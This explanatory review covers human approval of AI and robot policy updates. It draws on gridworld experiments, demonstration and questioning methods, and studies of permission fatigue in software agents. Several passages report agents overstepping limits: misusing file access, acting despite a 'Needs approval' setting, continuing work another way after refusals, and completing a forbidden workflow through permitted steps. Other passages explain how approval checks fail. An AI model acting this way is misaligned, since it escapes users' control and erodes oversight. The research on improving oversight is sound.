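A vacuuming robot that changed its policy overnight could show its owner the old and new behaviour side by side and ask which one to keep. Like the ThermoCoach emails, this would ask for explicit approval, but it protects the owner only if she can tell when the new behaviour is worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested how well people can do this, using a simulated agent (a program that acts by itself) instead of a robot.

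### Five rounds of corrections

The agent moved around a gridworld, a board of square tiles. It could collect coloured balls on its way to a goal tile and had to avoid lava. It gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 points for a red ball, 3 for lava and 0.1 for every step. The researchers showed all participants these values, so everyone had the same objective and the researchers could calculate which of two policies was better.

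After a tutorial, a quiz and three practice games, each participant went through five rounds:

1. The participant watched the agent play a board.
2. She went through a recording of the game and replaced the actions she disagreed with.
3. The software chose a new policy. It did not retrain the agent but picked from six policies that the researchers had trained beforehand with different objectives, for example with a strong or a weak aversion to lava. It proposed the candidate that agreed with the most corrections so far.
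4. She saw the old and the proposed policy play side by side. The researchers had told her that an update could make the agent worse.
5. She accepted or rejected the update.

An update could go wrong because different objectives can explain the same corrections. If a participant steers the agent around lava towards a blue ball, her corrections fit a policy that avoids lava, but they also fit a policy that prioritizes reaching blue balls and will cross lava on another board to get to them.

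The groups differed in what they saw in the fourth step.

| Group | What participants saw | Number analysed |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Only a notice that the agent had changed; the software adopted every update | 69 |
| Same board | Both policies on the board they had just corrected | 62 |
| Random board | Both policies on a board drawn at random from a set of 18 | 76 |
| Contrasting board | Both policies on the board where their scores differed most | 73 |

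The researchers recruited 308 people online. They excluded those who gave no relevant corrections or failed an attention check, which left 280.

### What people accepted

Solomon and colleagues scored each decision both by which policy was better on the board the participant had corrected and by which was better on average across the 18 boards. Average performance matters more for a robot that will meet many situations. In the control group, the automatic updates improved performance on the corrected board in 74 per cent of comparisons, but average performance in only 65 per cent.

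People who saw the contrasting board were best at choosing the policy with the better average (p = 0.003 against the same-board group, and p < 0.0001 against the other two). People who saw the same board were best at judging that board, but their advantage over automatic adoption was not significant (p = 0.088).

The largest difference was for harmful updates, which here include any that failed to improve the average. People judged 42.0 per cent of these updates correctly after seeing the same board and 72.7 per cent after seeing the contrasting board (p = 0.0002). The test statistic in the paper is consistent with 29 correct decisions out of 69 for the same board and 56 out of 77 for the contrasting board. With so few cases, the true gap could plausibly be from about 15 to 46 percentage points.

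The p-values also look somewhat too small. The paper reports U = 24,771 for the overall comparison between these two groups, but comparing 73 people with 62 people could give at most 73 × 62 = 4,526, so the test must have counted every decision separately. Each person could contribute up to five decisions, and one person's decisions are unlikely to be independent.

The better decisions led to better agents. After five rounds, the average score across the 18 boards was 9.77 with the contrasting board, 9.02 with a random board and 8.11 with automatic adoption. The contrasting board's score was significantly higher than the other two, but the paper doesn't report a significance test against the same-board group. The gain over automatic adoption was 1.66 points, a little less than the value of one green ball.

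Participants then chose whether to play a final game for a bonus themselves or let the agent play it. Those who had seen contrasting boards chose the agent most often, but the difference was significant only when compared with the random-board group. The contrasting-board group was also the only one in which people who chose the agent had better agents than people who played themselves (p = 0.006). The contrasting boards may therefore have helped people decide when to rely on the agent, as well as which version to keep.

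Participants did not notice this advantage. Their satisfaction with the demonstrations did not differ significantly, averaging 4.98 on a seven-point scale for the same board, 4.90 for the contrasting board and 4.61 for a random one. They rated the same board higher than the contrasting one for helping them see how their feedback changed the agent, at 5.06 against 4.55 (p = 0.042). A manufacturer that asked customers which demonstration was most helpful might well choose the one that hides harmful updates.

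### Why the same board misleads

The software had chosen the new policy because it matched corrections on that board, so the policy was likely to look good there. In the control group, 74 per cent of updates improved the corrected board but only 65 per cent improved the average, so at least 9 per cent improved the corrected board without improving the average. That is about a quarter of the 35 per cent that failed to improve the average. A user who watched one of these updates on the same board and accepted it had judged correctly what she saw.

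Suppose a person corrects a vacuuming robot for coming too close to her armchair, and the robot learns to avoid that whole half of the room. If she watched a replay of the situation by the armchair, the update would look like a clear improvement, but she would find the dirty carpet if she toured the room.

As a further explanation, Solomon and colleagues say that people tend to assume an update is an improvement, especially when it follows their own feedback. They connect this with automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. The bias probably contributed, but the experiment cannot show how much. The only group that saw no demonstration had no choice to make, so it is unclear how many updates people would have accepted without seeing one. A fifth group that decided after reading only the notice would have helped.

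A contrasting board can mislead people too. It shows the largest difference between the policies, but the policy that does better there may do slightly worse on the other 17 boards, and so worse on average. This may explain some of the 27 per cent of harmful updates that people misjudged after seeing a contrasting board.

### When approval is worth its cost

Even someone who recognises most harmful updates will reject some good ones, and answering takes time. The following rule for weighing these effects is this reference's own and does not come from the study. It uses six quantities:

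- p, the share of updates that are good
- d, the share of bad updates that the user detects and rejects
- f, the share of good updates that she rejects by mistake
- G, the gain from a good update
- L, the loss from a bad one
- c, the cost of asking her

A robot that adopts every update can expect a result of

pG − (1 − p)L

If it asks first, it can expect

p(1 − f)G − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c

Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that approval is better when

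(1 − p)dL > pfG + c

The left side is the loss the user prevents. The right side is the gain she gives up by rejecting good updates, plus the burden of asking her. The table uses the study's figures for p and d, an assumed value of 0.1 for f, and 1 for both G and L.

| | Same board | Contrasting board |
|---|---|---|
| Bad updates detected, d | 0.42 | 0.727 |
| Loss prevented, (1 − p)dL | 0.147 | 0.254 |
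| Gain given up, pfG | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| Highest cost at which asking is worthwhile | 0.08 | 0.19 |

Suppose a good update saves the vacuuming robot's owner ten minutes over the next few months and a bad one wastes ten. Asking for her approval is worthwhile only if she can watch the demonstration and answer in about 49 seconds with the same board, or just under two minutes with the contrasting one. Two real vacuuming runs would take far longer, so the robot would need to show her a short simulation or a few well-chosen clips.

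The value of f is uncertain. When improvement is judged only on the corrected board, people rejected about 10 per cent of improvements after seeing that board and 22 per cent after seeing the contrasting one. When it is judged on average performance, Solomon and colleagues report a small advantage for the contrasting board, so 0.1 is plausible for both. If f were 0.22 for the contrasting board, the highest worthwhile cost for that board would fall from 0.19 to 0.11.

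Approval becomes less useful as updates get better. With the same values of d and f, it does more harm than good once the share of good updates exceeds 81 per cent with the same board, or 88 per cent with the contrasting one, even if asking is no burden to the user. Above these thresholds, she loses more by mistakenly rejecting good updates than she gains by rejecting bad ones.

Greater harm from bad updates strengthens the case for approval over automatic adoption, but may also be a reason not to update at all. If a bad update does ten times as much harm as a good one does good, approval with the contrasting board is far better than automatic adoption, but its expected result is still 0.65 × 0.9 − 0.35 × 0.273 × 10 ≈ −0.37, before counting the burden of asking. A robot that kept its old policy would lose nothing. In that case the manufacturer would need to test updates before proposing them,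 or make them easy to undo.

The rule treats each decision as final and d as fixed. In practice a rejection might lead to a better proposal, and approval fatigue would lower d.

### Finding a contrast without the true score

Solomon and colleagues chose the contrasting board by scoring both policies with the same point values they had given the participants. A real robot has no such score for what its owner wants. If it did, it could compare the two policies itself without asking. Participants therefore achieved the 72.7 per cent with an unusually well-chosen demonstration. The researchers also acknowledge that the results may not apply beyond a simple gridworld with ready-made policies, and that their participants were not experts in a particular field.

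A robot can look for situations in which its old and new policies would act differently. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) describes a program called DISAGREEMENTS that does this for two agents. It runs one agent in simulation and checks at every step whether the other would have acted differently. If so, the program records the second agent acting alone for a few steps, then rewinds and follows the first agent to the next disagreement. Afterwards it repeats the process with the roles reversed.

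This produces far too many clips for a person to watch, so the program ranks them by where each pair of paths ends. Each agent estimates how good a situation is, and the program scales these estimates from 0 to 1. It adds the two agents' estimates for each end point, then takes the difference between the totals. Here are three invented cases.

| | First agent's end point, as rated by the first and second agent | Second agent's end point, as rated by the first and second agent | Difference |
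|---|---|---|---|
| Only one agent reaches a good place | 0.8 + 0.7 | 0.3 + 0.4 | 0.8 |
| The agents pass a car on different sides | 0.7 + 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.7 | 0 |
| Each agent prefers its own end point | 0.9 + 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.9 | 0 |

The first case gets a high rank and the second a low one, as Amitai and Amir intended. But the third also gets a low rank, though it is the case an owner would most need to see after an update to her robot's objective. If the old objective rewards a clean floor and the new one rewards quiet, the two policies' estimates could cancel out in the situation where she has to choose between them. A program for approving updates would probably need to rank these clips differently, for example by adding up how much higher each policy rates its own result than the other's.

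In a test with 74 people, the agents played Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. Participants identified the better of two agents more often with DISAGREEMENTS than with an earlier method that chose clips for each agent separately. The difference was significant for all three pairs of agents. With the earlier method, a single clip of the best agent hopping between logs seems to have convinced some people that the agent was indecisive.

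In a second test, 45 people compared the driving styles of simulated cars, such as which one kept a greater distance from others. DISAGREEMENTS had a significant advantage for only one of the pairs. Style is closer to what someone might want to know about a household robot, so the method may help less there than the Frogger results suggest. The method also requires a simulation of the robot's surroundings, because a real robot cannot undo an action such as dropping a cup.

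The user's own demonstrations can also substitute for the true score. In *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024) had 26 people teach a gridworld robot to reach certain places. After every five demonstrations, one group watched five simulated runs of what the robot had learned. The system counted a run as successful if it ended where one of the person's demonstrations had ended. The five runs had roughly the same proportion of successes and failures as runs from all the robot's starting points would, so people also saw where the robot went wrong.

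Participants then predicted the robot's next move and its final destination from random starting points. According to the paper, the group that watched the runs understood the robot better and taught it more efficiently. However, the system would count a run as a success if the robot reached the right place by any route, even if it drove over someone's homework on the way.

A prediction test could also show whether an owner understands an update before she approves it. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) uses such tests to teach people a robot's policy. Participants watch demonstrations, such as a robot weighing a longer route against driving through mud, and then predict what the robot will do in a new environment. But an owner who predicts the new policy's behavior perfectly may still not remember the old policy well enough to compare them.

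### Questions that show what the robot has learned

A robot's questions can also give people an idea of what it has learned. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) gives the example of an arm that puts away dishes. The arm has learned from its owner's earlier answers that it should stack the dishes, but not how high above the table to carry them. It shows her two movements and asks which she prefers. If one movement stacks the dishes and the other scatters them, she will think that the arm hasn't learned about stacking either.

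To avoid this, the robot summarises what it has learned with two numbers per feature: the average value it would produce if it acted now, and how much that value varies across the objectives it still considers possible. In the paper's example, the distance between the stacked dishes has an average of 0 and a spread of 0, while the height has an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.3. The robot assumes that people expect its questions to match this summary:

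P(question | summary) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − (μ, σ)‖²)

Here μ and σ are the averages and spreads in the summary, and μ_Q and σ_Q are the same quantities for the movements in the question. In both of the invented questions below, the robot carries the dishes at a height of 0.2 in one movement and 0.8 in the other.

| | Both movements stack the dishes | One stacks them; the other leaves them 1 unit apart |
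|---|---|---|
| Stacking distance: average, spread | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Height: average, spread | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.3 |
| Squared difference from the summary | 0 | 0.5 |
| Relative likelihood | 1 | 0.61 |

The first question fits what the robot has learned, so it gives the owner a better idea of what that is. A robot that chooses questions only to learn as much as possible about the height would not favor that question, because the heights are the same in both.

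Habibian and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the question with the highest value of

I + λ · b

I is the amount of information the robot expects to get from the answer. The probability b is how strongly the owner should believe in the correct summary after seeing the question, according to the robot's model of her. The model assumes that she remembers only the last few questions. The designer sets λ, and the paper recommends starting with 1.

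As the robot learns, each answer gives it less new information, so I shrinks towards zero and b increasingly determines the choice. By the end, both movements resemble what the robot would do on its own, and the question also previews the update. Habibian and colleagues prove this for people whose preferences stay the same and who answer consistently.

In an online survey, 50 people watched videos of questions chosen only to show what the robot had learned. They correctly inferred which preferences it was sure about (p < 0.001). A second survey of 50 people found no significant difference between questions that covered all the robot's uncertainties and questions that covered only one, though participants had only three preferences to keep track of.

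In simulations, a robot that chose questions only to gain information left simulated users as unsure of what it had learned as a robot that asked at random. Choosing questions only to show users its progress made the robot learn about as slowly as asking at random. A robot that considered both goals did well at learning and at showing what it had learned. This is weak evidence about real people, because the simulated users interpreted questions exactly as the robot's model assumed.

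Two studies with a physical robot arm are more convincing, although each had only ten participants. In the first, people answered eight questions on each of three tasks, once with the combined method and once with questions chosen only for information. They rated the two methods' final behaviour about equally, but found the combined method's questions easier to answer and more revealing (p < 0.01 for both).

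In the second study, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up, but let it learn the other preferences normally. After twelve questions from the combined method, participants recognised that the robot had learned where to put the cup but not which cup to pick up. With the purely informative questions, they were unsure about everything, including what the robot had learned.

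The same ten people also taught the robot to stack dishes and could stop whenever they thought it was ready to work alone. It was usually ready after two to four questions. Everyone answered all twelve of the informative questions, but with the combined method people stopped after about six. Choosing better questions therefore halved the total without any separate explanation. Under the rule for approval, the unnecessary questions count towards the burden of asking.

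These experiments tested whether people could recognise when a robot was unsure or had learned the right thing, but they did not include a robot that was sure of something wrong. Such a robot might put the cup on the wrong shelf in both movements. Its owner would probably notice, but she could only answer with the first movement, the second movement or "I don't know", so she could not tell the robot that both were wrong.

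### Tests on physical robots

Later studies with physical robots have mostly tested whether people understand what a robot plans to do or has learned so far, rather than whether they can choose between an old policy and a new one. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) had a robot look towards what it predicted was the right next action, so that its teacher could see what it had learned. *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (2021) describes a system that uses an augmented-reality headset to show a person the goals a robot arm has inferred for them, such as the shelves where the robot might put a cup. A wristband prompts the person when the robot needs guidance.

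*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) includes an experiment in which 12 people taught a robot arm to assemble a chair. The robot trained several neural networks on the same corrections and treated its plan as certain where the networks agreed and uncertain where they differed. Each person taught the arm three times: once seeing only its movements, once with a screen that marked its planned positions in green or red, and once with a headset that displayed those positions in the room and a wristband that squeezed when the plan was uncertain.

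When people had only the robot's movements to judge by, they misread what it was trying to do 35 per cent of the time. One person "corrected" it towards the right-hand chair leg while it was reaching for the left-hand one. Nobody made this mistake with the screen or the headset. The robot learned most accurately with the headset and wristband, but people preferred the screen, partly because the headset was heavy.

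This suggests that watching two policies run one after the other on a real arm may not be enough for users to decide whether to approve an update, because people can misunderstand a movement as they watch it. In a gridworld, it is obvious when the agent has picked up a blue ball. Colours would help with an arm, but they show only how much the networks agree, and networks trained on the same misleading corrections may all make the same mistake.

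A physical replay also takes time and can be dangerous. *Teaching the Teacher* (Moorman, Luebbers and colleagues, 2026) compared it with augmented reality and advice from a language model as ways to give feedback to people teaching a robot. Moorman and colleagues plan to offer all three in a study with care providers in a realistic home. Participants with no background in robotics will teach a pair of robot arms over two or three visits, and will choose the tasks themselves on the last visit.

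The researchers plan to measure the absolute difference between how well people think the robot performs and how well it actually does, which is close to what an owner needs to know before approving an update. Someone who expects 90 per cent success from a robot that achieves 60 will get the same score as someone who expects 30. Unless the researchers also report the direction of these errors, the measure will not show whether care providers tend to overestimate how well the robot has learned what they taught it.

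## Approval requests that people stop reading

The people who compared gridworld policies answered at most five requests each, and ThermoCoach sent each household a single email, so neither study can show how people respond to their fiftieth request. The best recent evidence comes from software agents, which use a language model to carry out a task by themselves, for example by editing files and running commands on someone's computer. Many ask permission before each risky step, and a single task can produce dozens of requests.

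This evidence is about requests for permission to act, but some of it should also apply to requests to approve updates. People who have approved forty harmless requests have little reason to read the next one closely, whether it is about a file or a lesson. Vague requests of either kind are also hard to judge.

Other parts of the comparison apply less well to robots. A vacuuming robot might propose one update a week, so its owner would take longer to form the habit of clicking "yes". A wrong lesson may take weeks to show, whereas a deleted file is missing at once, but the lesson is usually easier to withdraw than the file is to recover.

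People often answer approval requests by clicking "Always allow," which permits the current action and also changes what the agent will do later.

### Damage that approval did not prevent

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Harm was confirmed in 158 of them, and the rest described attacks or weaknesses. User review contributed to 105 reports. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval, for example in "YOLO mode", a setting that lets the agent act without asking, and 31 involved requests that told the user too little. These add up to 111, so six reports must belong to both groups.

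Users in YOLO mode had switched off approval requests. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to fatigue, since a session can otherwise involve hundreds of requests. Some users may have just wanted to save time from the start.

Closer attention would not have solved the problem of uninformative requests, because they showed a command instead of its effects. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Similarly, if a robot asked "May I update my cleaning policy?", its owner would not know what changes they were approving.

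The collection includes only cases that someone reported, so it cannot show how often approval prevents damage.

### What a "yes" is worth after fifty requests

Users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Careful users would approve just as many if 97 per cent of the requests were harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users have stopped reading them.

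A blog post by Hyrax reports a more informative test, in which human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 commands known to be dangerous, or 13.6 per cent. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automatic reviewer blocked 937, or 89 per cent, and its rate did not fall. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it used its comparison of manual and automatic review to explain why it was making automatic review the default on several plans.

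Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they handle approval requests. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent skimmed them and 20.6 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, the sample was recruited through contacts and online communities, and the real share of careful readers is probably lower.

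The interviews suggest why attention drops. One person "stopped caring" because the requests kept looking alike. Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third approved requests without much thought when facing a deadline. In the survey, though, 76.6 per cent said they were more careful when checking requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6 per cent said the same of unexpected requests.

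Salerno and colleagues conclude that a system should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect habit, fatigue or time pressure. Suppose a vacuuming robot asks every evening whether it may start. It initially gives even odds that its owner minds, and it assumes that she reads each request and would approve 95 per cent of them if she didn't mind but only 5 per cent if she did. After two approvals, the robot calculates odds of 361 to 1 (19 × 19), a 99.7 per cent probability, that she doesn't mind. But if she approves 97 per cent of requests whether or not she minds, even thirty approvals are no evidence of how she feels about vacuuming.

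A refusal can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued the work another way. The interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that systems distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. This distinction would also help with updates, because an owner who rejects "I won't vacuum after eight" may object to the hour or may not want the robot to infer quiet times at all.

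### Fewer requests or more control

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. They found that commercial agents often make users choose between frequent requests and automatic decisions they can barely influence. With one permission set to "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot still created a draft email without asking, apparently because a language model had classified the user's instructions as implying consent.

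Wang, Li and Tian (2026) describe a similar trade-off in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. They examined 59 papers, 26 security plugins and 21 agent systems in use, 15 of which asked users to approve individual operations. They found no type of safeguard that combined a low burden with strong protection, although they rated both by judgement rather than measurement.

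"Always allow" reduces the burden but widens what the agent may do, and Wang and colleagues note that systems have no principled way to narrow the permission again. Michael and Roesner found that only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or revoke permissions later. Two others learned from users' decisions to allow or deny actions but gave users no way to prevent or undo the learning. Both would repeat the first Nest thermostat's mistake with the visiting daughter, because they treat a single decision as valid in every later situation.

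Wang and colleagues argue that people have to stay involved. One of their reasons is that many companies independently chose to ask users, but this is weaker now that Anthropic has changed its default. Another is that some decisions depend on facts that are missing from the request, which even a perfect model could not supply. This second reason applies especially well to learning. An automatic reviewer can often recognise a dangerous command, but it cannot work out from a thermostat's records that the daughter is leaving on Sunday.

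### Rules, plans and levels of risk

If people tire of individual requests, they could write rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this with a simulated day of agent actions. Participants could set each category of action to "allow", "ask" or "never". These rules protected them less than approving each action individually. Agents carried out 148 actions that went too far for participants who set rules, and those participants had personally approved 133 of them.

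Participants often used the rules to postpone the decision. The agent should not have taken any of the actions involving private data, but 23 of 35 people chose "ask" for that category and only 10 chose "never". The participants who wrote rules then saw fewer requests for harmful actions than the other groups, but approved a larger share of them. They may have felt that writing the rules had already dealt with the risk.

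Another option is for the user to approve a plan before the work begins. According to Hyrax, users of Claude Code reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual requests. Hyrax infers that people read plans carefully. They are certainly doing more than clicking "yes", but they may reject a plan because they want a better design. The figure therefore doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

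Errors can also occur after the user approves the plan. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps rather than only the final result, because an early error can spoil everything that follows. A learning robot's equivalent of a plan might be one proposed lesson about quiet times that covers vacuuming, mopping and moving chairs. The owner would answer one question instead of three but have more consequences to think through.

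Agents can also ask for approval only when an action is above a certain level of risk. The previous section's rule for weighing approval gives a rough estimate of when asking is worthwhile. Suppose that 1 per cent of an agent's actions are dangerous, that each takes five hours to repair, and that users never refuse a harmless action. Hyrax reports the detection rates below, and the last row assumes that people catch their usual share of the dangerous actions that the automatic reviewer misses.

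| Situation | Dangerous actions the user catches | Longest interruption worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Early in a session | 17% | 31 seconds |
| After 50 requests | 5% | 9 seconds |
| After 50 requests, with automatic review first | 5% of those the reviewer missed | 1 second |

For the first row, 0.01 × 0.17 × 300 minutes is 0.51 minutes, or about 31 seconds. A click takes less than nine seconds, so even a tired user can be worth asking if nothing else protects her. Once an automatic reviewer has removed most of the danger, her answer adds almost nothing. There is no equally good reviewer for a robot that has learned a false preference, so a designer cannot simply copy this solution.

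Zhong and colleagues sort requests by whether the user can undo the effects. Their file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes back from the real files until the user accepts or discards them together. While the agent works, YoloFS asks only about sensitive access, such as reading a private key, which can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99 per cent of the time, as often as without YoloFS, and needed fewer answers from the user. In 11 other tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the user would have to spot the damage at the final review, among the changes she wanted.

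### Showing what approval would do

A request may look harmless because the danger comes from an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the type of action are permitted, but the file contains invoice details the user wanted to keep private.

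Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge requests like this with one of four displays. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions.

| What people saw | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action, including the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
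| The same, with the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The consequence display connected the steps in a statement such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows," but did not show whether this broke the instructions.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising those facts around the consequence reduced harmful approvals by an estimated further 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful actions whether they saw the log or the consequence display. A single sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

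Volunteers with the plainest display still refused 45 per cent of harmful actions, far more than the testers in the Hyrax figures. The two tests used different tasks, and the volunteers also had easier conditions, with only 12 requests to judge, half of them harmful. Someone who sees one harmful request in a hundred would probably become less alert.

Better information also takes longer to read. At these median times, 50 decisions would take about 14 minutes with the short description and 28 minutes with the consequence display. Showing consequences for every request might bring back the fatigue the display was meant to prevent, so this remedy suits a small number of important decisions, which could include updates to a robot's policy. Instead of asking "Learn quiet times?", the robot could say "I'll stop vacuuming between seven and nine, so the living room will be cleaned on two days a week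 instead of five."

### Approving what an assistant remembers

Storing a memory is also an update. An assistant with long-term memory that asked before saving every fact would soon produce the same stream of requests as a programming agent, but if it never asked, it could record a passing remark as a lasting preference.

Users could review new memories together once a week, much as YoloFS lets a user review an agent's changes at the end, and they would be interrupted less often. But if a new memory has no effect until the review, a vacuuming robot will keep disturbing someone who has already told it to stop. If the memory takes effect at once, the user may live with a mistake for several days, and withdrawing it won't undo anything the robot has already done.

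A reasonable compromise would be for the robot to apply lessons that restrict it immediately, and ask the user before applying lessons that allow it to do more. If it wrongly learns to stay out of a room, the room goes uncleaned, but if it wrongly learns that it may enter the bedroom, it invades someone's privacy. The request should include the remark the lesson came from and the date of the remark, so the user can recognise when she meant it only as an exception. She also needs a way to delete the lesson later, since she may approve it without reading the request.

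### Who approves a robot's new policy

Learning sometimes happens in a laboratory, where engineers combine recordings of many attempts and train a new policy. *RoboLineage* (2026) describes software that organises this process and records which evidence led to which policy. Laboratory operators confirm the release of a new policy, and the people who will eventually live with the robot have no part in the process.

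In one of the paper's examples, a robot fails to grasp an object with its gripper off-centre. The software finds the point of failure in the recording, keeps the recording out of the main training data and stores it as evidence of a weakness. It also detects that the data include too few grasps from that part of the table and recommends collecting successful ones there. Before training, it freezes the list of recordings so that engineers can later trace a policy back to them.

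After training, the software evaluates the new policy and recommends deploying it, holding it back, returning to an earlier version or collecting more data. It lists the evidence for the recommendation, the risks and the version to return to if something goes wrong. An operator can therefore see whether the software recommends holding a policy back because the tests covered too little or because the robot now fails at something it used to do well.

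This arrangement also reduces the number of decisions people have to examine. In a test with 500 recorded attempts, the software and a panel of experts chose the same use for the recording in 482 cases. The software sent 74 for human inspection, and operators later changed 18 decisions. If all 18 were among those 74, operators changed about a quarter of what they inspected, so they had more reason to pay attention than someone who rejects 3 requests in 100.

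With RoboLineage, the time spent on work other than collecting data fell from 89.7 minutes to 13.7 for each batch of 30 attempts. Policies trained on recordings selected with RoboLineage succeeded in 92.7 per cent of trials on average, compared with 93.1 per cent when experts managed the selection. The tests did not separately measure whether operators made better release decisions. They also covered only three combinations of robot and learning method, on tasks such as handling objects on a table.

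The stages of this process show that a home owner decides little by agreeing to be recorded. The last column is a suggestion and not part of RoboLineage.

| Decision | Who makes it in RoboLineage | What a home owner could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Record an attempt | The operator | Which rooms the robot may record, and when |
| Use the recording for training | The software, unless an operator overrules it | Whether the recording may leave the house or help train other robots |
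| Release the new policy | The operator, after a recommendation from the software | Whether her own robot switches to it |

A robot's maker needs separate permission to operate the robot remotely and to train on the session. If a robot can't load the dishwasher, its maker might offer to have a person control it from elsewhere. An owner who accepts has agreed to help with the dishes and to someone seeing her kitchen during the session. The maker could also use the session as a training demonstration, but she has not agreed to that unless the maker asked her.

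Laboratory operators can judge better than an owner whether a policy drops more cups, because they can run dozens of trials under controlled conditions. However, they can't tell whether she minds a faster but noisier robot. They could approve a policy as safe and competent for general use, then let her choose between it and the version she already has. Most owners would need to make that choice only a few times a year, so they would be more likely to read the request.
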